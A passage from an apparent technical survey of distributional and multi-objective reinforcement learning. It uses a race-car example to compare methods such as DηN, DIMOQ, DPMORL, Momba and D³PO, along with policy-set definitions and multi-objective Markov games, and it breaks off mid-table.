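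The failure in endless runs occurs because the agent can keep postponing its reward. In an example from Ávila Pires and colleagues, an agent can either stop and collect 1 or wait and collect nothing. Stopping one step later still gives a positive return, so waiting never appears to reduce the chance of beating 0. The agent may therefore wait forever and collect nothing. This problem does not arise in a race that always ends.

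Distributional dynamic programming cannot match a chosen distribution, such as a return of 0 in half the races and 1 in the other half. Always returning 0 and always returning 1 are equally far from that target, but an even mixture of the two matches it exactly. The value of an action therefore depends on what the agent does in other branches of the race, so comparing actions at a single state is not enough to choose between them.

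For the same reason, the method cannot compare actions directly by their CVaR, the average over the worst fraction of runs. It can still maximise CVaR with the shortfall utility by searching over starting stocks. The starting stock equals −b, where b is the threshold in the earlier CVaR formula, so one trained policy can cover several levels of risk.

When runs are limited in length and undiscounted, the method can also optimise a goal that no reward can express, even if the state includes the stock. Under this goal, a policy scores 1 if its return is certain not to fall below zero, and 0 otherwise. The goal would be hard to use with a learned critic, because a policy predicted to fail in one race out of a million scores 0, the same as one predicted to fail in every race.

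### The DηN agent and its gridworld tests

Ávila Pires and colleagues built DηN (Deep η-Networks) to test the idea with neural networks. It is a quantile critic that takes the stock as an extra input and picks the action with the highest average utility of stock plus future return. During training, each run starts with a random stock so that one network learns to handle many targets.

The first tests used four-by-four grids. In one, the agent had to produce a chosen total return by combining visits to a cell worth 2 and a cell worth −1. Over 30 training runs, its return missed the target by at most 0.15 on average for targets between −8 and 7. In another, with γ = 0.5, the agent learned to delay collecting a reward until discounting had reduced the reward to the requested value.

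With the CVaR goal, the agent chose a safe exit when α was small and more often chose a riskier exit with a higher reward as α increased. However, it sometimes collected nothing, a poor result at any level of risk. The researchers trace this to errors in the critic that made every action appear to have no shortfall. The agent then chose at random while its negative stock grew, until no future reward could make up for it.

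They also tested the opposite goal, the average over the best runs, which suits searches where one excellent solution is worth many failures. On the riskiest path, three cells each gave a reward of 1.5 or nothing with equal probability, so a fixed policy that took this path would get nothing in 12.5 per cent of runs. The agent got nothing in only about 3 per cent. If the first gamble failed, the best result was impossible and all actions had the same utility, so the agent chose at random and often left the path.

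Another test resembles the race car's trade-off between time and a limit. The agent lost 1 point per step and α points for each unit its second return fell below a required minimum. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign on time and would reward slow runs.) The table gives the average number of steps to the exit.

| Required return | Optimal policy | DηN, α = 50 | DηN, α = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
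| 3 | at most 10 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| 1 | at most 8 | 11.6 | 11.8 |
| 0 | 5 | 5.9 | 12.1 |
| −6 | 3 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| −7 | 3 | 3.4 | 6.0 |

With α = 50, the average shortfall was between 0.05 and 0.20 when the required return was positive, and zero otherwise. Raising α to 500 nearly eliminated the shortfall but made the agent much slower. At a required return of 0, it took a long detour to collect a reward it did not need. The researchers suggest that α multiplies small errors in the predicted shortfall, so the agent keeps an unnecessary safety margin. A huge penalty on an empty battery could make a car slow for the same reason.

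### Choosing the score in Pong

In Pong, Ávila Pires and colleagues gave DηN a target for the difference between its score and its opponent's. With a target of −2, for example, the agent must lose by two discounted points.

| Target | Average discounted return | Average miss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

The agent came close to every target score except 4. The researchers suspect the training data contained too few useful examples of such high scores.

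The researchers could not reproduce the results without a technique called stock editing. The stock does not affect how the ball moves, so they could take a recorded sequence, replace its starting stock with a random one and recompute the later stocks. For the race car, stock editing lets a race driven on a budget of 10 units also provide training data for a budget of 12.

They also cut the games from 30 minutes to 25 seconds. With γ = 0.997 and 15 actions per second, a point scored after 25 seconds changes the discounted return by 0.32, and a point scored after a minute by 0.07. With these settings, a place gained at the end of a 270-second race would count for about five millionths of a place. The race car would need a discount factor much closer to 1, or would need to make decisions less often.

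When there are several objectives, DηN stores only the marginal distribution of each return. These marginals are enough for the time and shortfall test, but generally not for a utility that counts places only if energy use stays within a budget.

### Learning with joint distributions and the stock

In *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues extend C51 to a grid of return vectors. Their algorithm, MO-CDQN, adds the rewards collected so far to every point on the grid, applies the utility function to each sum and averages the results, weighted by the predicted probabilities. It tends to choose the actions with the highest averages.

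As the paper describes it, the critic predicts future returns from the state and action alone, and the agent uses the stock only when it scores its options. This can mislead the agent when several decisions remain, because its later choices, and therefore its future returns, also depend on the stock. Ávila Pires and colleagues call an earlier method with the same limitation only partly stock-augmented.

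Chouaki and colleagues compared MO-CDQN with two methods that learn a policy directly. Expected Utility Policy Gradient (EUPG) learns from the utility of complete runs, and MOCAC adds a distributional critic so that it can learn before a run ends. They tested the methods on Fruit Tree Navigation, where the agent chooses left or right at each branch of a tree and receives a reward vector at the end. With two objectives and their product as the utility, the best MO-CDQN policy scored 0.360 after half as many training steps as the other methods, which scored 0.296 (EUPG) and 0.135 (MOCAC). When the utility was the larger of the two returns, EUPG and MOCAC did slightly better, both scoring 0.885 against 0.855 for MO-CDQN.

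These results provide little evidence about the benefit of the stock, because the stock stays at zero until the last step of this task. Chouaki and colleagues also used only three of the benchmark's six objectives, because the grid grows quickly with each added objective.

### Planning with tree search

If the team has a fast simulator, the car can also plan during the race. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible futures by simulating many runs from the current situation. Each run follows promising branches, adds a new one, plays on to the end and updates the scores of the branches it used.

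The distributional version by Hayes and colleagues adds the rewards already collected to those of each simulated future and applies the utility to the total. In the two-stage race, a search that starts after the agent has spent 7 units of energy would therefore give a utility of 0 to every simulation in which the agent attacks both rivals.

To decide which branches to explore, the search keeps several rough estimates of the average utility at each branch. Every estimate starts as the fraction 1/1. After a simulation, the search flips a coin for each estimate and, on heads, adds the utility to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. If an estimate includes two simulations with a utility of 2 each, it becomes (1 + 2 + 2)/(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.67. The search then draws one estimate at random for each action and follows the action with the highest estimate. Actions with few simulations have widely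 scattered estimates, so the search still tries them sometimes.

Röpke and colleagues point out that these estimates describe the search's uncertainty about the average utility, not the return distribution that a distributional critic learns.

Hayes and colleagues averaged their tests over 10 runs and gave every algorithm the same number of simulated runs per decision.

- **Investing:** With a risk-averse utility, the best policy was to invest nothing. The tree search found it after about 400 episodes, while Q-learning, a standard method based on average returns, never settled on a stable policy.
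- **Fishwood:** An agent has 13 steps to catch fish and gather wood, and each fish counts only if there are two pieces of wood to cook it. The tree search did best, followed by EUPG. Q-learning and C51, which both ignored the rewards collected so far, learned nothing useful.
- **Power generation:** The agent controlled one generator in a city's power supply during a storm. The tree search did best, ahead of Q-learning, EUPG and C51.

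Fishwood gives the clearest evidence for using past rewards, because whether the agent needs more fish or more wood depends on what it already has. Hayes and colleagues also attribute the power generation result to the use of past rewards, but the utility there was a weighted sum, so past rewards do not change the best action. The advantage must have another cause, such as more efficient exploration. Hayes and colleagues also suspect that 51 bins were too coarse for C51 in this task.

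The search can also handle SER, the utility of the average returns, by storing average return vectors and applying the utility to them. In a version of Deep Sea Treasure with shark attacks, it reached the best utility after 100 episodes, while Q-learning with the same utility never reached it.

### Combining search with a learned critic

Tree search on its own repeats much of its work at every decision. Expert iteration, the approach behind the game-playing program AlphaZero, trains a network to imitate the actions that a slow search selects. The network then guides the next round of searches, which produce better training examples.

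Röpke and colleagues adapt this approach to several objectives in two ways. The first adds the stock to the state and trains an ordinary critic on the final utility. The second, DISCO (Distributional Search with Complex Objectives), trains a generator network that produces possible return vectors for each state and stock. It evaluates a position by averaging the utility of vectors sampled from the generator.

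They tested both with AlphaZero and with Gumbel AlphaZero, a variant that works better with short searches, using five random seeds. In Deep Sea Treasure, the two kinds of critic performed about equally well, even when a random action replaced the agent's choice in a quarter of the steps. They also performed similarly in a puzzle game with three colours of tiles when the utility was the sum of the three scores. But when the utility was the lowest of the three scores, Gumbel AlphaZero learned a significantly better policy with the ordinary critic than with DISCO, and the researchers have not found the cause.

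The evidence so far does not show that DISCO produces better policies for a fixed utility. Its possible advantage is that the team can reuse the learned distributions if its priorities change. The agent could score each action under the new utility and take the best one, although the predicted returns would still assume that it follows the old policy afterwards. Röpke and colleagues had not yet tested this or a version of the search that penalises variation in utility.

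They prove a bound on how much a policy trained for the new utility could improve on the old policy. If the old and new utilities never differ by more than 0.1, the best average under the new utility is at most 0.1 above the old policy's average under the old utility. Switching to the new utility can lower the old policy's average by at most 0.1, so retraining can gain at most 0.2.

A team with several trained policies can also combine them for a new utility. At each step, the agent uses that utility to compare the policies' return distributions from its current state and stock, then follows the best policy. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that the combined policy is at least as good as each of the originals if the distributions are accurate and the utility meets their conditions.

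## Building a set of policies when preferences are unknown

A race team may not know its utility function until the day of the race, when the weather and the championship standings determine how much a finishing position is worth. The designer can train a set of policies in advance. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, divide the work into three phases: an algorithm computes the set, one policy is selected once the user's utility is known, and the agent runs that policy. The set should contain a good policy for every utility function the team might have and leave out policies that no team would choose.

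### Four sets of policies

One average return Pareto dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. Röpke and colleagues, who gave the example of the two treatment plans, define a similar relation for whole distributions. For two objectives, let

F(v) = P(Z₁ ≤ v₁ and Z₂ ≤ v₂)

be the probability that both returns are at or below the thresholds v₁ and v₂. A policy distributionally dominates another if it meets two conditions:

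1. Its F is no higher for any pair of thresholds.
2. On at least one objective its marginal distribution is strictly better, so that the chance of a return at or below a threshold is never higher and sometimes lower.

These two relations lead to four sets.

| Set | A policy stays in unless | Meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | a mixture of other policies' averages Pareto dominates its average | weighted sums |
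| Pareto front | another policy's average Pareto dominates its average | any increasing utility of the averages (SER) |
| Distributional undominated set (DUS) | another policy distributionally dominates it | SER, and single runs (ESR) for risk-averse users |
| Convex distributional undominated set (CDUS) | a mixture of other policies distributionally dominates it | single runs (ESR) for risk-averse users |

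The DUS contains the other three sets. It contains the Pareto front because distributional dominance implies a Pareto-dominant average, so no policy on the front can be distributionally dominated. The convex hull, the smallest set, lies inside both the Pareto front and the CDUS. In general, neither of those two contains the other, although the CDUS included the whole Pareto front in every experiment that Röpke and colleagues ran.

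Weighted sums could not find the policy with returns (4, 4), which lies between the policies with returns (10, 0) and (0, 10). It is on the Pareto front and in the CDUS but not in the convex hull.

To see what the CDUS removes, suppose three policies differ only in the number of places they gain.

| Policy | No places | One place | Two places | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
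| Bold | 50% | 0% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Hesitant | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.9 |

Neither rival dominates the hesitant policy, because the steady one never gains two places and the bold one fails more often, so the hesitant policy stays in the DUS. But a coin flip between steady and bold gives 25, 50 and 25 per cent, which is better than the hesitant policy at every threshold. The coin flip's expected utility is the average of the two policies' expected utilities, so any team that wants more places prefers at least one of them to the hesitant policy, which is why the hesitant policy is not in the CDUS.

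### A case the guarantee does not cover

Röpke and colleagues prove that a distributionally dominant policy has a higher expected utility, but only for some utilities. Take two policies whose returns are both better when higher:

- X gives (1, 1) or (0, 0) with equal probability.
- Y gives (1.05, 0.05) or (0.05, 1.05) with equal probability.

Y distributionally dominates X. On each objective, Y returns 0.05 or 1.05, while X returns 0 or 1. For any pair of thresholds, Y is no more likely than X to have both returns at or below them. For example, the probability that both returns are at or below 0.5 is 0 for Y and 0.5 for X. The DUS therefore excludes X.

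Now suppose the team's utility is u(a, b) = a + b + ab, which increases in both objectives when returns are not negative. X scores 3 or 0, an average of 1.5. Y scores 1.05 + 0.05 + 0.0525 = 1.1525 every time. The team therefore prefers X, but the DUS excludes it.

The theorem rules this case out by requiring

∂²u/∂a∂b ≤ 0

An extra unit of one objective must not become more valuable as the other increases. The function a + b + ab violates this condition because an extra unit of a is worth 1 + b, which increases with b.

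The condition works because it implies u(1, 1) + u(0, 0) ≤ u(1, 0) + u(0, 1). A user whose utility function meets it likes an even gamble between (1, 0) and (0, 1) at least as much as X, and Y is that gamble with 0.05 added to every return. The inequality fails for a + b + ab, where the left side is 3 and the right side is 2. With a + b − 0.3ab, which meets the condition here, X scores 0.85 and Y scores 1.08.

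Röpke and colleagues call users who meet the condition multivariate risk-averse, because they avoid the gamble that contains the worst outcome. Many race teams would not qualify, because they value one objective more when they also achieve the other. Examples are a team that needs both speed and leftover charge in the same race, and a team that counts places only if the car stays within its energy budget. The product utility in the treatment example also fails the condition, so the theorem does not guarantee that the balanced treatment stays in the DUS. It does stay, because the other plan does not dominate it.

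The earlier paper by Hayes and colleagues includes the same condition in its main theorem for two objectives. Its later definitions drop the condition and refer to all increasing utilities, but the example of X and Y shows that this is too broad. One of those definitions compares how often both returns exceed their thresholds, instead of how often both fall at or below them. The two tests agree when there is one objective but can differ when there are two. X exceeds (0.5, 0.5) on both objectives in half its runs and Y never does, so this definition keeps X. It suits utilities whose cross-derivative is zero or positive, and a designer who knows that the team wants both results together could use it to prune policies.

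### A stricter test that keeps X

Cai and colleagues' method, DPMORL, avoids the problem by using a stricter relation. One policy dominates another only if its expected utility is at least as high for every non-decreasing utility function and the two distributions differ. X has a higher expected utility than Y under a + b + ab, so Y no longer dominates X.

It is impossible to check every utility function one by one, but an equivalent test compares the outcomes directly. One policy dominates another if their outcomes can be paired, matched by probability, so that in every pair the dominant policy's outcome is at least as good on every objective. Y fails this test because each of its outcomes is worse than (1, 1) on one objective, so none can be paired with it.

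This test removes only policies that distributional dominance would also remove, so the remaining set contains the whole DUS. It also contains the best policy for every strictly increasing utility, whether or not the user is risk-averse. However, it may be even larger than the DUS, which is already hard to compute.

### Computing the undominated set with DIMOQ

DIMOQ, the algorithm of Röpke and colleagues, stores a set of return distributions for every state and action where ordinary Q-learning stores one average. It first takes random walks through the environment to estimate how likely each next state is. Then, after each action:

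1. It collects the distributions stored for the next state and removes the distributionally dominated ones.
2. It multiplies the remaining returns by γ and adds the observed rewards.
3. It picks one distribution for each possible next state and mixes them according to the transition probabilities. It does this for every possible combination.

The third step can produce many combinations to store. If an action can lead to either of two states, and each has ten undominated distributions, there are 100 combinations, because the agent can follow a different plan after each outcome. To limit this number, the algorithm rounds the distributions and clusters similar ones when a set grows too large, so it only approximates the DUS.

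A linear program then reduces the set to the CDUS. For each policy, it searches for weights on the other policies such that the mixture's F is no higher than the policy's at any threshold pair, and maximises the total gap between their marginal distributions. If the gap is above zero, it removes the policy. For the hesitant policy, the coin flip lowers the chance of gaining no places from 0.30 to 0.25 and the chance of gaining at most one from 0.80 to 0.75. The total gap is 0.10, so the program removes the hesitant policy. If only the marginals are available, a variant approximates F by multiplying them.

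Röpke and colleagues tested both steps on random problems with two objectives, using five seeds for each size and a single processor core.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Actions | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Maximum steps | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Average run time | 1 min 21 s | 1 h 49 min | 17 h 1 min |
| Average size of the DUS | 13 | 372 | 639 |
| Share of the DUS in the CDUS | 95.7% | 61.3% | 53.0% |
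| Share on the Pareto front | 39.9% | 6.3% | 3.4% |
| Share in the convex hull | 36.1% | 2.9% | 1.3% |

Run times for the large problems ranged from under 10 hours to almost 28 hours. A race car has a continuous state and makes thousands of decisions, so DIMOQ in this form is not feasible for it. Even after pruning, more than 300 policies remain on average in a large problem. That is too many for a team to inspect by hand, though a computer could score them all once the team has a utility function.

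The share of policies on the Pareto front shows how many a designer discards by comparing only averages. Some of the discarded policies may not be the best choice under any realistic utility function, because the DUS excludes only policies that another one dominates. Röpke and colleagues expect real problems to have more structure than random ones, so the proportions could differ there.

### Generating utility functions with DPMORL

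DPMORL generates a varied collection of utility functions and trains one policy for each, rather than finding every undominated policy. Cai and colleagues prove that the best policy for any strictly increasing utility function is undominated under their definition, so no policies need pruning if training succeeds.

Each utility function is a small neural network that takes a return vector and outputs one number. Its weights are zero or above and its activation functions never decrease, so a higher return never lowers the output. Training makes the networks differ from one another by increasing each one's distance from its nearest neighbour, in both values and slopes. Adding a hundredth of the average return to the output makes each function strictly increasing.

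An ordinary algorithm then trains a policy for each utility, using the stock and the telescoping reward from the previous section. In the main experiments, Cai and colleagues trained 20 policies for 10 million steps each and gave every competing method 20 policies as well. Each cell of the table shows the result for DPMORL, followed by the result for the best of the other methods. Expected utility here means the best weighted average return that the set of policies offers, averaged over many choices of weights. The last column shows the probability of meeting randomly generated limits on the returns, using the best policy in the set for each group of limits.

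| Task | Expected utility | Hypervolume | Limits met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,493 / 2,374 | 12.2 million / 5.0 million | 0.76 / 0.47 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,190 / 413 | 8.6 million / 2.8 million | 0.82 / 0.64 |
| MountainCar | −29.9 / −37.4 | 8,664 / 8,053 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Deep Sea Treasure | 6.70 / 5.93 | 8.68 / 10.28 | 0.90 / 0.85 |
| Fruit Tree | 6.89 / 6.98 | 16.4 / 7.5 | 0.67 / 0.65 |

In Deep Sea Treasure, DPMORL had the lowest hypervolume of all the methods but the highest expected utility. The largest gains were in the two robot tasks, Hopper and HalfCheetah.

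The first two measures depend only on average returns, so they reveal little about the distributions DPMORL is designed for. The third does depend on distributions, but Cai and colleagues drew its limits from the range of returns that DPMORL's own policies achieved, which may favour DPMORL. The paper also reports two expected utilities for the same 20 policies in HalfCheetah, 1,190 in the main results and 1,749 in a separate test of different numbers of policies, without explaining the difference or giving error bars for either. In that test, 20 policies did better than five on most tasks, but five were enough in MountainCar.

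In *Momba*, Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues (2026) had trouble reproducing DPMORL. The published code did worse than they expected on seven simulated robot tasks. It does not seem to add the accumulated returns to the state, although the DPMORL paper says it should. These returns matter for non-linear utilities, as the two-stage race showed, but adding them made the results even worse. The poor results may be partly due to the researchers' set-up, because they lacked the values that the code uses to scale returns.

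### Spreading a set along the Pareto front

If a team cares only about averages, the set only needs to cover the Pareto front. Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, keep a population of policies and improve each one in the direction of the shortest mixture of the objectives' gradients. If that mixture's length is above zero, a small step along it improves every objective by the same amount.

For the task gradient (2, 0) and energy gradient (−1, 3) used earlier, the best weights are 2/3 and 1/3, which give the mixture (1, 1). Its dot product with each gradient is 2, so a step in this direction improves both objectives equally, and the agent can take it without a preference between them.

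Improving every objective equally does not spread the policies out, so Hu and Luo divide the space of average returns into angular regions and pick one of the best policies from each to improve next. Late in training, they also fill the largest gaps by tuning policies on either side. On seven simulated robot tasks, they report better and more stable fronts than PGMORL's, an earlier method that used a learned model to predict which policies and weights would improve the front most.

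### One network for every trade-off

Separate policies have to relearn the same basic skills. For example, a car that favours time and a car that favours energy must both learn to steer through a corner. A preference-conditioned policy shares this learning by taking the desired trade-off as an extra input, usually a vector of weights that add up to 1. The training program draws new weights at the start of each episode, and the agent learns to maximise the weighted return for whatever weights it receives. The team can then change the same network's behaviour by setting new weights, even during a race.

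This saves storage and often training time, but one network has to represent very different behaviours. Work in 2026 has focused on making that easier.

In *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026) train the network on more reward functions than it will need. Their method, MORL-FB, turns a reward function into a short code by averaging learned features of recorded states and actions, each multiplied by its reward. The policy takes this code as input instead of the preference weights. During training, the method computes the code from a small random batch of records, so the same weights produce a slightly different code each time and the agent practises many related tasks. Codes drawn purely at random worked poorly because most had little to do with the objectives. Chen and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, especially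 when training used only a few preferences.

Other designs are closer to standard algorithms. *PCHC* (2026), a paper on humanoid robot control, uses one critic for the basic task and one for each objective, then combines their normalised estimates in a weighted sum. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) proves that its underlying optimisation converges, and builds a deep version that covers a continuous range of preferences.

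### Momba

In Momba, Štafa and colleagues asked whether better networks alone would be enough. They kept the earlier algorithm CAPQL almost unchanged and replaced its small, plain networks with an architecture that had worked well for single rewards. CAPQL gives the agent a bonus for acting less predictably. The bonus makes flat stretches of the Pareto front curve outwards, so a weighted sum can select each point with its own weights.

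Momba makes three changes to the networks:

- It rescales the observations and the network's internal features to a standard size.
- It rescales the network's weights after every update.
- It replaces the critic's single average with a categorical distribution over 101 bins.

The critic takes the preference w as an input and predicts the distribution of the weighted return w·Z. Because the weighted return is a single number, the critic needs only one row of bins, not the grids that make joint distributions so demanding to compute. The training program divides each objective's rewards by its highest return so far, which keeps the weighted return within the bins and stops an objective with large numbers from dominating. It draws new preferences uniformly.

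Momba was tested on seven simulated robot tasks, with ten seeds each. Its hypervolume was about 35 per cent higher than that of PGMORL, the runner-up, and its expected utility was about 16 per cent higher. Compared with CAPQL, its hypervolume was about 132 per cent higher and its expected utility about 35 per cent higher. Momba used 1 million training steps, while PGMORL used 12 million to 120 million. On the four-legged robot Ant, Momba reached PGMORL's final performance after 100,000 steps. PGMORL did better only on Swimmer, where the uncertainty ranges overlap.

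Momba's networks have about ten times as many parameters as CAPQL's. To see whether size explained the gains, the researchers varied the critic's size and tested both a categorical critic, which predicts a distribution, and a critic that predicts only averages, each with the plain and the improved network. A larger plain network that predicted only averages still did poorly. The plain network with a categorical critic matched or beat the improved network that predicted only averages, so predicting the distribution was a major source of the improvement. Among the rescaling methods, rescaling the observations accounted for about 55 per cent of the benefit, according to Shapley values, which average each component's contribution over all combinations of the others.

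Štafa and colleagues also tested a critic with a separate categorical output for each objective, so that it learned the marginal distributions. The agent then weighted the average of each. The hypervolume was nearly the same as when the critic learned the distribution of the weighted return. This is expected, because Momba chooses actions only by their average weighted return, which can be calculated from the marginals. Separate marginals are more useful if the designer also wants to see the predicted time and energy, and they do not appear to reduce performance.

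Both versions compare only averages, so the test does not cover teams that care about combinations of results in one race. As with C51 on Atari, it remains untested whether the distribution helps with handling risk. Momba's fronts on two of the robots had gaps, which the researchers attribute to weighted sums. Only one task had three objectives.

### When the network ignores the preference

A policy conditioned on preference weights can learn a single compromise and follow it whatever weights it is given. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trace this partly to conflicts between the objectives. In their robot tasks, the gradients of different objectives opposed each other in 36 to 53 per cent of training steps. Adding up the weighted objectives before the update cancelled 60 to 65 per cent of the learning signal.

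PPO, a standard algorithm, limits how far one update can change an action's probability. Ambadkar and colleagues' method, D³PO, applies this limit to each objective separately and weights the results afterwards. Suppose attacking has an advantage of +3 on places and −3 on energy, at equal weights. If the agent adds these before applying the limit, the total is 0 and it learns nothing from the attack. With D³PO, the two effects still cancel while the probability of attacking stays within the limit. Once that probability has risen past the limit, the places objective stops raising it, but the energy objective can still lower it. This change therefore helps only when the limit is active, which Ambadkar and colleagues found was the case in a substantial fraction of updates.

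D³PO also penalises the network for treating different preferences alike. During training, it compares the action probabilities for two nearby sets of preference weights and requires the probabilities to differ in proportion to the distance between the weights.

When every method was trained for 5 million steps, D³PO's hypervolume on a humanoid robot was nearly twice that of the best competitor. In a building-control task with nine objectives, its hypervolume was about 22 per cent higher than the runner-up's, and three of the five competitors did not finish within five days. When the researchers removed either of the two changes, the humanoid policy collapsed to a single trade-off. PGMORL had a hypervolume of zero on the humanoid in this comparison, but it came second to Momba on the humanoid when Štafa and colleagues trained it for 120 million steps. How these methods rank seems to depend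 on their training budget as well as their design.

The common measures can miss a collapse. Hypervolume does not depend on which weights produced which result. Expected utility is calculated as if the team gets the best available policy for its weights, even if the network produces that behaviour only when given different ones. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) compared a conditioned agent with two agents that received no preference. In a team battle game, one of the agents without a preference had a hypervolume of 1.33, against 0.37 for the conditioned agent.

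One proposed test uses a rank correlation to check whether a higher weight on an objective leads to a higher return on it. A value of 1 means that the two always rise together. Suppose the team raises the car's energy weight in five equal steps and the car finishes with 2, 4, 3, 7 and 9 per cent of charge. Only the second and third results are out of order, so the correlation is 0.9. In Tetris, the correlations for all three objectives were between 0.70 and 0.87. In Snake, the correlation was 0.96 for avoiding death but −0.66 for eating the remains of other snakes, so raising the weight on eating remains tended to lower the return on it. Averaging the correlations across objectives would have hidden this difference.

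Hindsight relabelling, a training shortcut, can make the problem worse. It takes a run that missed its requested trade-off and stores it as if the trade-off it achieved had been the request. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a one-legged hopping robot that keeps falling over within a few dozen steps. Every run achieves roughly the same narrow trade-off, so relabelling replaces the varied preferences requested during training with that one. Similarly, if a race car kept crashing in the first corner, relabelling would record every run as a request to save energy and gain no places.

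### Which approach suits the race car

The choice of method depends on what the team won't know until race day. If the team cares about season averages and is unsure only how to weigh the objectives against each other, a preference-conditioned policy like Momba is a good starting point.

If single races matter and only a limit, such as the energy budget, is unknown, a network that takes the stock as an input, like DηN, is more suitable than one that takes weights.

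If even the shape of the utility is unknown, training a small set of policies for varied utilities, with the stock included in each policy's state, is more practical than computing the full undominated set. The designer can simulate each policy a few thousand times and save the complete return vectors. Once the team chooses a utility, it can score 20 policies from their saved returns in seconds, without further training.

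## Adding several opponents or competing tasks

The training methods so far work best when rivals behave consistently, because a critic's predictions go out of date if the rivals are also learning. The designer therefore has to decide how the agent should represent its rivals.

### Three ways to represent a rival

Suppose the car attacks a rival that defends 30 per cent of the time at a corner. If the rival yields, the car gains a place and spends 3 points of charge. If the rival defends, the car gains nothing and spends 5. The outcome, written as (places gained, change in charge), is (1, −3) with probability 0.7 and (0, −5) with probability 0.3.

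The simplest choice is to treat the rival as part of the environment, so that the critic learns this mixture directly. If the rival then learns to defend 80 per cent of the time, the average gain falls from 0.7 to 0.2 places, the average cost rises from 3.6 to 4.6 points, and the critic has to relearn the distribution from new races. If the rival keeps adapting, the critic's estimate may always be out of date. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason ordinary Q-learning does poorly against opponents that learn.

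The agent can instead model the rival separately. The critic stores a return distribution Z(s,a,b) for each rival action b, and another model estimates p(b|s), the probability of b. Mixing these distributions in the proportions p(b|s) gives the return distribution for the car's own action a. At this corner, the agent only has to update p when the rival changes, because the outcomes (1, −3) and (0, −5) stay the same. Over a whole race, the separation is incomplete because Z(s,a,b) also depends on the rival's later moves.

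The designer can also give each rival its own reward. With a single reward for places, passing rival A and passing rival B both count as +1. Separate rewards distinguish them, which is useful if A is the team's main competitor for the championship but unnecessary if the team only counts places. These rewards express the team's preferences and do not help to predict the rivals, so the designer can combine them with either of the other choices. However, they add objectives, which makes the joint distribution harder to learn.

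### Vector-valued Markov games

A vector-valued Markov game adds opponents to the multi-objective Markov decision process. *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL* (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) gives each player its own set of actions and fixes the number of steps at H. At every step, the players observe the state s and choose their actions a and b at the same time. The next state and the reward vector depend on s, a and b.

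Yu and colleagues treat several opponents as a single opponent whose action combines all of theirs. Two rivals with five actions each become one opponent with 25. This is a cautious assumption for a race, because it allows the rivals to coordinate perfectly against the car, although they are usually also competing with each other.

### Reaching a target on average

In a game with one objective and two opposed players, there is a best average result that the agent can guarantee whatever the opponent does. With several objectives there is no single best result, so the team can name a target set of acceptable average returns, such as at least one place gained and at most 12 points of charge used. The set is approachable if the agent can bring its average return over many races arbitrarily close to the set, whatever the opponents do. David Blackwell introduced this idea in 1956 for games with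 a single step.

For example, suppose the car and a rival each decide before every race whether to use an extra battery boost. The car's team wants to use the boost as often as the rival does over the season. No fixed policy can guarantee this, because if the car boosts in half its races, the rival can boost in all of them or in none. But the car can keep count and follow a simple rule:

- If it has used the boost more often than the rival so far, it does not boost.
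- Otherwise it boosts.

When the totals are equal, the car boosts and ends the race either level or one ahead. When it is one ahead, it does not boost and either stays one ahead or returns to level. The totals never differ by more than one, so after 100 races the averages differ by at most 0.01.

The rule works because the car has a good reply to every fixed boost rate the rival might choose. A closed, convex target set is approachable exactly when such a reply always exists. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, which rules out targets like "either gain a place or save energy".)

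Yu and colleagues extend the idea to games with many steps and unknown transition probabilities. Before each race, their algorithm finds the direction from the target set to the average return so far. It uses this direction to turn the reward vector into a single reward, then computes a policy that pushes the average back towards the target even if the opponent resists as well as it can. After the race, it updates its estimates of the transition probabilities. It also favours rarely tried actions to improve these estimates.

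They prove that after K races, with high probability, the distance to an approachable target is at most a constant times

√(min(d,S) · d · H⁴ · S · A · B / K)

where d is the number of objectives, S is the number of states, and A and B are the numbers of actions of the agent and the opponent. (The formula leaves out a logarithmic factor.) Halving the bound takes about four times as many races. If the target is out of reach by a gap of δ, the bound becomes δ plus the same term, and the algorithm does not need to know δ in advance.

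Against fixed opponents, the bound has H³ in place of H⁴ and no factor B. With 100 steps and 25 combined rival actions, it is 50 times smaller for the same number of races, ignoring constants. The improvement depends on estimating how much future returns vary, which is impossible when the opponent's policy is unknown and may change. The algorithm can also minimise a convex objective, such as average race time, while it approaches the target, but only against fixed opponents. This requires that some policy meets the target and that the target set overlaps the achievable returns rather than only touching their edge.

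Unusually, these guarantees hold even while the opponents learn. However, they assume a finite number of states and actions, which a real race car does not have. They also cover only average returns, not the spread of single races, so they suit season targets. Their benchmark is what the agent could achieve against a hostile opponent, so the agent may miss easy gains against a weak one. Yu and colleagues note that competing with the best possible reply to the actual opponent is computationally infeasible in these games.

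### When no stable outcome exists

If every player has its own utility function, training may never settle. A stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020) prove in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* that every finite one-step game with reward vectors has at least one equilibrium under ESR, the average utility of single runs. Applying each player's utility to each outcome turns such a game into an ordinary one, and John Nash proved in 1951 that ordinary finite games have an equilibrium if players may randomise.

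Under SER, the utility of average returns, there may be no equilibrium. In one of their games, both players receive the same return vector (x, y):

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
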